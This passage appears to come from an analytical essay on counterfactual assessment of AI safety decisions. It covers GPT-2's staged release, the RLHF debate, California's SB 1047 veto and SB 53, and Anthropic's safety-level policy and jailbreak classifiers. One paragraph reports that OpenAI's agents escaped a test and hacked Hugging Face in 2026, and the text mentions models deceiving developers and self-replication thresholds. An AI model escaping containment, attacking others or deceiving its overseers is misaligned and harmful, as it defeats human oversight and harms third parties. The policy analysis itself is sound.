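The last two rows describe the same events and differ only in the alternative. A supporter of the laboratory will quote six months and a critic minus three, and both can be right. They need to say whether they are judging the decision to withhold the model or the decision to announce it.

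An assessor also has to define "access" and "equally capable model". A paid service that blocks certain requests gives the public much less access than a model that anyone can download and alter. The assessor should choose these definitions before comparing dates, because otherwise they could easily pick the ones that give the answer they prefer.

The formula is easiest to use when a company held something back. The date of the first actual release is then on record, and the company's own files should show when its model was ready. The formula is much harder to use when a company released something first and we want to know how much sooner the public got it. We then have to estimate when a rival would have released it if the company had not.

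### GPT-2 and public access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first and released the others over the following nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) call this staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, and explain that it left time between releases to study the risks and benefits as the models got larger.

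The table uses two OpenAI updates on *GPT-2* from that year, the August follow-up and the November release post. The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people to rate the credibility of each model's text out of ten.

| Parameters | Release in 2019 | OpenAI's wait | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | None | – |
| 355 million | May | 3 months | 6.07 |
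| 774 million | August 20 | 6 months | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 5 | Almost 9 months | 6.91 |

The natural alternative is that OpenAI published everything in February. This requires changing very little of the actual history, since OpenAI had the finished model and publishing it would have been normal. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) of the teaching and research group fast.ai called the decision to withhold it unusual because AI researchers were generally very open about sharing their models. He also reported that academics who worked on language were mostly hostile to the decision, and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

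It is less clear when another developer first released a model at least as large as the full GPT-2. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet released a full-size model to the public. In November, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. The public therefore first got a model of at least that size between August 20 and November 5, so the delay was between six and nine months. Size is only a rough guide to quality, so the delay was closer to nine months if the larger models wrote worse text than GPT-2.

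OpenAI could not have maintained even a six-month delay alone. By August, several other groups had copies of the model or the means to make them, and any of them could have ended the delay by posting a file. The delay therefore depended partly on the restraint of people outside the company.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 looks worse when compared with saying nothing at all. The groups that replicated the model had a published paper and a working small version to guide them. If OpenAI had said nothing in February, some of them would probably have built such a model later or not at all. We don't know how much later, so we can't say whether the announcement sped up replication more than the withholding delayed it.

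From August to November, the staged release withheld a model that was only slightly more convincing than the one already available. In the Cornell survey, the credibility score rose by 0.65 points between the 355-million-parameter model and the 774-million-parameter model, and by 0.19 between that model and the full one. OpenAI cited this small final gain as a reason to release the full model.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.

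Supporters of staged release could take the absence of misuse as proof that it worked, and critics as proof that nobody needed protecting. The critics' argument is somewhat stronger. Criminals had access to the 774-million-parameter model for over two months and don't seem to have done anything noticeable with it, and a model that scored 0.19 points higher would probably not have led them to misuse it. But OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat, and two months is a short time to catch a careful propagandist.

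In the story of the fires, the hour is valuable only if firefighters are on the way. OpenAI used some of its time to give the full model to four research organisations, including Cornell and Middlebury, and to build a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It had estimated in August, though, that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The researchers got a head start over anyone who wanted to abuse the model, but nine months was not long enough to produce a detector that could work by itself.

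### GPT-2 and other laboratories' release decisions

OpenAI also aimed to change how the field decides what to publish. That effect needs its own evidence, because it might not have happened even if the delay succeeded, or it might have outlasted the delay by years.

Some laboratories became more cautious in 2019. OpenAI wrote that a team at Hugging Face, a language software company, and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted staged release. The joint team withheld the large versions of its model, Grover. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as equal in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

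The third world is worth checking here too. The Grover team was studying machine-written propaganda and how to detect it, which gave it its own reason to be careful. It might have kept the large versions back without OpenAI's example. AI21 Labs is better evidence because it justified the size of its release by citing what others had released, so it was clearly paying attention to them. The field's usual practice before February 2019 would have led it towards releasing everything.

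All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which wanted its experiment to succeed and would naturally have noticed the laboratories that followed its example. The larger models that appeared before November show that some developers did not follow it.

Evidence of a lasting change is weaker. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, perhaps out of the same caution it had shown over GPT-2. By then it was also selling access to its models, which gave it a good commercial reason to keep the weights private. Either motive could have been enough. Under Dyrkolbotn's rule, we can't attribute the decision to the norm alone unless a document from the time supports that.

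The two effects also overlapped in 2019. If OpenAI's example persuaded the groups that had replicated GPT-2 to keep their copies private, the new norm partly explains why the delay lasted as long as it did. An assessor who credits OpenAI with both a six-month delay and six months of restraint by other laboratories counts the same months twice.

### Human feedback and the arrival of ChatGPT

People argue about whether a safety measure slowed AI development in the case of GPT-2, and about whether one sped it up in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed the technique for language models, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. If the technique made that success possible, a safety project may have made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

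Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) argued that RLHF research had only a small effect on timelines, the dates by which people expect very powerful AI. His argument depends heavily on what other people would have done. Companies could have trained a chatbot to imitate good examples of conversation, which he thought worked nearly as well. The more valuable the technique became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it for profit. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the people working on AI, so they probably accounted for a small fraction of its progress. He also expected that slower progress at first would have led to faster progress later, an effect that needs separate treatment.

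Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He called this a wild guess.

The longest reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and credited human feedback with at least half of that. He denied that the technique would have been developed anyway. In the year and a half after GPT-3, he wrote, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own version except Anthropic, which shared much of its staff with the original team. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

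Part of this disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting all spending on AI in 2023, including internal spending at companies like Google, and estimated it at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total. Relative to Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

They still differed about time. Christiano thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the effect was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go to the most ambitious laboratories. If human feedback deserves half the credit, his figure implies at least four to eight weeks for the technique. Christiano's figure of a few days is much smaller, but it measures one person's contribution rather than a whole technique or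 product, so quoting the two figures side by side exaggerates the dispute.

Christiano and Habryka disagree most seriously about the alternative world. Christiano assumed that OpenAI would have released a chatbot trained on good dialogues, and that the public would have liked it about as much. He thought ChatGPT impressed people mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because they had not noticed how far language models had come since 2020. In his view, they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Habryka assumed that a chatbot trained without human feedback would have kept saying offensive things, as earlier ones had, and that no company could have made it a mass product.

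OpenAI had sold access to two similar models, one trained to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and a later one trained with full reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better. But the earlier model had also learned from human ratings, so those comparisons don't show what companies could have done without human feedback. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

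The other evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostile replies. Habryka cited guesses by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without the technique, and concluded that the next best method produced a product nobody could sell. One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that better models did not, even ones trained without reinforcement learning.

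Both tests are imperfect, but Sydney bears more directly on the question. As another commenter suggested, human feedback may help a chatbot much more by preventing bad answers than by improving good ones, and fear of bad answers often keeps a company from launching. An average score on ordinary questions would not capture this effect.

One commenter objected that if others would have developed the technique anyway, as Christiano argued in his defence, his work did no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. His position is consistent as long as the good and the harm came at different times. He believed that safety researchers benefited from starting years before the technique had much commercial value, and that by the time it did, other people would have had it. So his defence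 holds only if others would have had the technique by about November 2022. He also conceded that much of the follow-up research had not worked on the models of the day, which reduces the value of the early start.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) looked back on the exchange and concluded that alignment techniques speed up AI development because they make AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press. He described human feedback as crucial to the launch of ChatGPT. That may well be true, and Christiano could still be right, because one thing can cause an outcome that another would soon have caused anyway, as when fire A burns down a house that fire B was about to reach.

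Christiano's fire B, the other people who would have done the work, seems to have depended on fire A, the original safety research. When Habryka asked who those people were, Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. But Schulman also worked at OpenAI, and Habryka thought safety was one of his motives too. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first project to apply human feedback to language models, had moved to DeepMind. We can't assume that these people would have done the same things without the original safety research.

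Christiano is probably right that someone would have developed the technique eventually, since the idea is fairly simple and the profits were enormous. Habryka has the better case for late 2022, although competing efforts may have been lacking only because nobody yet knew how much a good chatbot was worth. Google is the best candidate for an independent rival. By early 2022 it had trained a conversational model, LaMDA, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it had not opened the model to the general public when ChatGPT appeared. A dated launch plan for LaMDA from before November 2022 would be better evidence than either man's estimate in weeks.

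## Following the alternative past forward

After showing that a decision could have gone another way and checking what rivals were about to do, an assessor still has to show that the alternative decision would have led to the claimed outcome. The assessor writes down each step from the decision to the outcome, notes the evidence for it, and stops at the first step that has none.

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good case to practise on. It would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law from the same state senator, Scott Wiener, so it isn't obvious how much the veto changed.

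### The probability of a chain of steps

The probability of a whole chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links have already happened:

P(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ | A) = P(S₁ | A) × P(S₂ | A, S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | A, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Here A is the antecedent and S₁ to Sₙ are the links. The conditions matter because one link often makes the next more likely. For example, companies are more likely to obey a law after a court has upheld it, so an assessor who has already assumed that the court upheld it should use the higher probability.

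In Lebow's example of a long chain, Mozart lives to 65 instead of dying at 35, and invents a style to rival romanticism. Other artists adopt it, romanticism loses influence, nationalism stays milder, and Europe avoids both world wars and the Holocaust. Lebow counts at least five steps. If each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With eight steps, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

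Lebow calls the 3% the probability of the consequent, but it is the probability of this one story. Europe could also have avoided the wars by a route that had nothing to do with music. The probability of the consequent is the sum of the probabilities of every route that leads to it, so the figure for one route is a minimum.

Five steps that can each succeed or fail make 32 possible sequences. If each step has a 50% chance of success, every sequence has about a 3% chance, yet one of them has to happen. Real history looks just as unlikely when told in enough detail. In August 2024, hardly anyone would have predicted a veto, then an expert report, then a new bill from the same senator, then Newsom's signature exactly a year after the veto.

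A low product is therefore a reason to doubt one detailed story, but, as Lebow also points out, it is not evidence that history would have ended up in the same place. The claim that something would have differed may need only one or two links, and can be nearly certain even when every detailed story of how it would have differed is improbable.

### Side effects and later reversals

A single chain leaves out everything else the antecedent changes. Lebow compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting one spring shifts the others. In his example, if Nixon had won in 1960, Castro would probably have been overthrown, but Nixon would also have appointed a different defence secretary. That secretary would have chosen a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, who would have affected promotions further down. Different officers might then have been in charge around Cuba in October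 1962, and the behaviour of individual officers mattered in that crisis.

Nobody can trace every side effect of a change to the past, so Lebow asks researchers to consider only the most important ones and how they might change the probability of the consequent.

Later events can also cancel a change, which Lebow calls a second-order counterfactual. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada came close to success in 1588. With better weather, better communications or different decisions by local commanders, Spain might have landed an army, which would almost certainly have conquered England. But Philip II's successor, Philip III, was a much less capable ruler with an overstretched empire, and Martin and Parker think the English would soon have thrown the Spanish out.

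So a Spanish victory might have made little difference to who ruled England in, say, 1650. Lebow adds that even a short occupation could have had lasting effects that Martin and Parker did not consider. An assessor has to say which outcome would return to its old course, because others might not.

### If Newsom had signed

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override needed 27 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), and 54 in the Assembly. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists only 48 Assembly votes for the bill, and the Senate left the veto pending. One person's decision settled the matter, so supposing that Newsom signed the bill changes the past very little. The bill would also have become law if he had let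 the deadline pass without acting.

Newsom had support for either choice. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used the models in risky settings. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

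The rewrite stays minimal only if Newsom keeps these opinions in the alternative past. He signs a bill he still thinks has the wrong design, and this affects what he does next.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power in training. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down promptly. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which mostly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

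These duties would probably have begun in January 2025, because California laws usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Yearly outside audits and the largest penalties would have started on January 1, 2026. A state agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue rules updating which models the law covered.

### A path on which developers change their conduct

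Supporters of the bill might tell the following story about what a signature would have led to.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The main duties start in January 2025 and remain in force | California's usual timetable | Powerful opponents had reason to sue |
| Developers write safety plans and follow them | Sixteen companies had promised similar plans in Seoul that May | Following a plan can cost far more than writing one |
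| A developer adds a safeguard or delays a model when it otherwise would not have | The ban on risky releases gave company lawyers a reason to insist | Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without the law |
| The change prevents a serious harm | None | None |

Suppose an assessor gives the first three links probabilities of 70%, 90% and 40%. These figures are invented, but assume the first two rest on some evidence and the third is little better than a guess. Their product is about 25%, but it would be 6% if the third figure were 10%, and 50% if it were 80%. Because the result depends almost entirely on the link with the least evidence, reporting the range is more honest than reporting 25%.

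The assessor should stop there. Nobody has identified a harm that a different safeguard in 2025 would have prevented, so a fourth figure would only make the result look more precise.

Several developers published safety plans voluntarily, so the trajectory starts to differ only at the third link.

### A path on which others blunt the law

Newsom might have weakened the law after signing it. Under the bill, the governor would have appointed five of the nine members of a new Board of Frontier Models, subject to Senate confirmation, and the board would have had to approve the rules on which models the law covered. The agency and the board could have exempted many models by raising the computing threshold, without a vote in the legislature.

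Wiener's opponents might also have won amendments. There is good evidence that they had the influence, because Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the later bill, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. An ordinary amendment passed in 2025 would have taken effect in January 2026, when SB 1047's audits and largest penalties were due to start. The legislature could therefore have removed the strictest parts of the law before they applied, though the safety plans and the ban on risky releases would already have been in force for a year.

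A court could have acted sooner, but the evidence for this is weaker. The companies' opposition shows they had a motive to sue, but gives little indication of whether a judge would have agreed with them.

The federal government is a more serious threat to this alternative law. SB 1047 gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so Congress could have overridden it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) recounts that President Trump later issued an executive order to discourage state regulation of AI. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. Despite this pressure, SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was still in force that November.

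That is some reason to think SB 1047 would have survived too, but the comparison is imperfect because SB 53 can't stop a company from releasing a model, and the state may let developers meet its reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. A law that could block releases would have been a more tempting target and might have provoked federal action earlier than SB 53 did. As with Lebow's mattress, an assessor can't put SB 1047 into 2025 and assume Washington would have behaved exactly as it did.

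The two paths can both be partly true. A developer might have changed one release in 2025 before an amendment weakened the law in 2026. Amendment has the best support of the ways to weaken the law, because Newsom's objections and the later lobbying both point towards it.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help develop guardrails for AI, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, on June 17.

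Three weeks later, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced that he would turn SB 53 into a transparency law based on the group's recommendations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also cites the group in its opening findings. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

The two bills compare as follows.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
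| Main duties begin | January 2025, on the usual timetable | January 1, 2026 |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Companies largely choose the content, then must follow it |
| Release of a model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it promptly | No such duty |
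| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not compulsory |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations, where there is harm or an imminent threat; also damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's fuller duties, including the safety plan, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These duties mostly hold a company to its own promises, and the attorney general can sue if it breaks its published plan. SB 1047 would also have held companies to an outside standard, so a developer could have broken the law even if it followed its own plan perfectly, if that plan was careless.

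SB 53 therefore brought California part of the way back to the path it would have followed without the veto. This is the reverse of Lebow's second-order counterfactual, in which later events bring the alternative history back toward the real one. Either kind of return reduces the lasting effect of the decision.

It is harder to say how much the expert report contributed. The order of events and the law's text both suggest that the report influenced it, but politicians have good reason to credit experts for a bill they want to pass. The main ideas can't have originated with the report, because SB 1047 already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill.

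The report probably mattered more as a reason for Newsom to sign. He had asked for rules with a better basis in evidence, and he could now cite a group he had chosen. But he might have signed something similar without it. Bommasani and colleagues describe how AI changed after the veto, including models that reasoned through problems in many steps and growing evidence that AI could help novices with dangerous weapons. Newsom could have learned of those changes elsewhere. Drafts of SB 53 from before and after the report, and his staff's comments on them, would help separate the report's influence from that of the changes in AI.

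If Newsom had signed SB 1047, he would have had less reason to commission the report, and Wiener would have had little reason to propose SB 53. An assessor therefore can't add SB 53 to the alternative past as a later improvement on SB 1047. The assessor can't carry over other states' laws either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) states that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Without SB 53, those states might have copied SB 1047, or a fight over it in California might have deterred them. There is little evidence to choose between these guesses.

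### What the veto changed

The best-supported effect is a one-year delay in California's legal duty to publish a safety plan, which began in January 2026 instead of January 2025. Beyond the signature, this conclusion assumes only that the law would have taken effect when California laws usually do. However, the delay was in the legal duty, and a company that had already published a plan might have behaved the same way in both years.

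The change in liability is larger and has lasted longer. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first harmful violation. That is ten times SB 53's maximum, and the gap grows with the cost of training. Without the veto, these penalties would have been available from January 2026 unless someone had weakened the law first. Nobody knows whether the attorney general would have used them.

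The veto removed the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. California has since moved back towards some of these. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up voluntary assessments by independent organisations from January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Moses reports that in September that year Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory verification and kill switches. If the state adopts both, the veto will look more like a delay of several years than a permanent change.

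The difference in incident reporting has already come up in practice. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law's text also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but with the same exception for tests.

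SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If OpenAI's models were large and costly enough for the law to apply, the company would probably have had 72 hours to report the hack, though its lawyers could have disputed that the risk had increased. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is a fair defence of the law, but it does not help with an incident that has already happened.

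SB 1047 would probably have required a report of an incident like this one, but we can't say that OpenAI would have filed this report in the alternative past. After a year and a half under a stricter law, it might have run different tests or used better barriers.

No public document shows that a particular model would have come out later, or with different safeguards, if Newsom had signed SB 1047, but private documents that show this may well exist. For a month after the legislature passed the bill, every large developer had to consider that it might become law. If a company's lawyers wrote a compliance plan that September, before anyone knew about the veto, it would show which releases and safeguards they expected to change.

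## Tracing a safety standard's influence on company decisions

A compliance plan written before Newsom's veto would connect a law to decisions about particular models. Political scientists look for such connections through process tracing, which tests a causal claim against documents and testimony about each link between cause and outcome. The method suits frontier safety frameworks because a single company's records could show how it turned a rule into a filter, or why nobody acted on the rule.

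### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Suppose that Alder, the invented AI company, has a written safety policy, and that its latest model comes with a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. If the policy caused the filter, the policy, or at least a draft of it, must have existed before Alder decided to build the filter. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test, because a claim that can't get through the hoop is ruled out. Passing the test proves little, since Alder could have written its policy first and then built the filter because a large customer wanted one.

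In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. For example, Alder's head of sales might write to ask for a launch without the filter, and the chief executive might reply that the policy forbids it. Many true claims have no such message to support them, because people settle things in conversation.

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should move our belief:

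odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Say we start out undecided, at 50%, which is odds of 1. The chances in the middle columns are invented.

| What we learn | Chance if the policy caused the filter | Chance if it didn't | Our belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is older than the filter | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| The policy is newer than the filter | 5% | 40% | 11% |
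| The chief executive's message exists | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| No such message exists | 70% | 98% | 42% |

The message is much stronger evidence than the dates because it is 15 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while the right order of dates is only about 1.6 times as likely. A hoop test, such as the order of dates, is most informative when a claim fails it.

The last row assumes that someone has read all of Alder's messages. If outsiders had only a 1-in-100 chance of seeing the message even if it existed, not seeing it would lower our belief from 50% to 49.9%. Anyone studying a real AI company from outside is in a similar position, so not finding a smoking gun is very weak evidence that a framework did nothing.

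### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the next level.

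OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024 (Pistillo, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, 2025). Companies made further commitments at the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each agreed to publish a framework that set out which risks it would consider intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025.

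The Seoul summit does not deserve credit for all twelve frameworks that now exist. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve as published following the summit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their first versions. For those three, the claim that Seoul caused the companies to adopt frameworks fails a hoop test.

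AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, which helps narrow the claim further. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as having published no framework for severe risks: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI on its own devices. That leaves seven original signatories that the Seoul commitments could have prompted to write a first framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

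The timing suggests that the deadline prompted some companies to write frameworks. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. A year later, Williams and Freund still counted twelve in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. If companies had been writing frameworks only for their own reasons, we would expect a few more to have appeared in that year. But the companies willing to write one may already have done so by March 2025.

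Whether other companies copied Anthropic is harder to establish. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) claimed that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. The order of events and the texts of the policies are consistent with this claim. But in its first policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the group now called METR, for developing the idea, which METR was pitching to developers in 2023. The British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies that autumn. Two companies that listen to the same adviser may produce similar documents without either copying the other. An internal OpenAI email bringing its own framework forward because Anthropic had just published one would be much stronger evidence than the dates.

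### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

The best-documented effect of any framework is the protections Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3. The most important were classifiers, separate language models that scan users' questions and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of material. At first they blocked only material about biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to defeat jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also mentions more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

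Anthropic was working towards the policy's standard well before the launch, as it must have been if the policy caused these protections. In October 2024 it published a plan for meeting ASL-3 with four layers of defence: access rules for trusted users, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described all four as in place and matched them to the policy's criteria one by one. Anthropic therefore did not invent the connection to the policy after the launch.

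The claim has passed its hoop test, but a company might still use its policy as a label for work it would have done anyway. The best evidence against this comes from Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes that Claude would not have become as resistant to these jailbreaks "in the absence of something very much like the RSP." He says researchers worked on the classifiers largely because they were under pressure from the policy to stop jailbreaks. Many departments with other priorities then had to fit the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap, update them and persuade partner companies to run them too. Karnofsky thinks that without an official goal, only some teams would have cared about this, and the protection would have been weak.

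Karnofsky helped to invent this type of policy, so he has a reason to think well of it. His post appeared on the same day as the company's announcement, which makes the same claim, so we should count the two as roughly one piece of evidence. But he criticises the old policy in much of the post, and he says he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got. He also reports that when colleagues wanted to loosen the classifiers, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Dated messages in which they made this point would be smoking-gun evidence that the policy influenced the company's decisions.

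The main rival explanation, that customers would have demanded the same protections, is unlikely for the classifiers. If anything, customers opposed the classifiers. They use computing power and sometimes block innocent questions, so Anthropic had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions.

A better rival explanation is that Anthropic's managers were worried about biological weapons, and that this worry led to both the policy and the classifiers. The company tested Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time, found that it did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold, and left it under the older standard. The policy required this, but worried managers might have done the same without a policy. Only Karnofsky's account of how the departments worked together distinguishes the two explanations, and it supports the policy explanation.

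The case for the security controls is more mixed. Anthropic describes many of them as best practice at other security-conscious organisations, so business customers might well have got them without the policy. The exception is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that rate, and the company could notice. Karnofsky credits the policy with much of the effort on this limit, but worries that it drew attention away from dull, general security work. The policy may therefore have changed which protections Anthropic built more than how secure it was overall.

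### When the company rewrites the rule

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It also replaced some of the tests named in the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area did not design its tests to give the required safety margin. It judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk at most.

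Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these failures, most of which no outsider could have found. But it dealt with several of them by changing the policy. It extended the limit from three months to six and acknowledged that current methods could not measure the safety margin with confidence.

A more important change came on May 14, 2025, the month Claude Opus 4 launched. ASL-3 security had required protection against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with permission to use the weights, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The amendment may therefore have recorded what most people already understood, or it may have removed a requirement that the company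 was about to miss. Messages from the week before the amendment would show which explanation is right.

Version 1.0 also promised that Anthropic would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic added some higher capability thresholds in March 2025 and activated ASL-3 that May, but in February 2026 it still described the safeguards for higher levels as largely undefined.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It moved the stronger safeguards for more dangerous models to the industry list, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear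 lead over everyone else or when all its relevant competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control.

Anthropic said it made the revision because its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the original design and says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. If so, the arguments that led to the revision began around early 2025, before Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to anything, and an assessor should start with the memos from that time.

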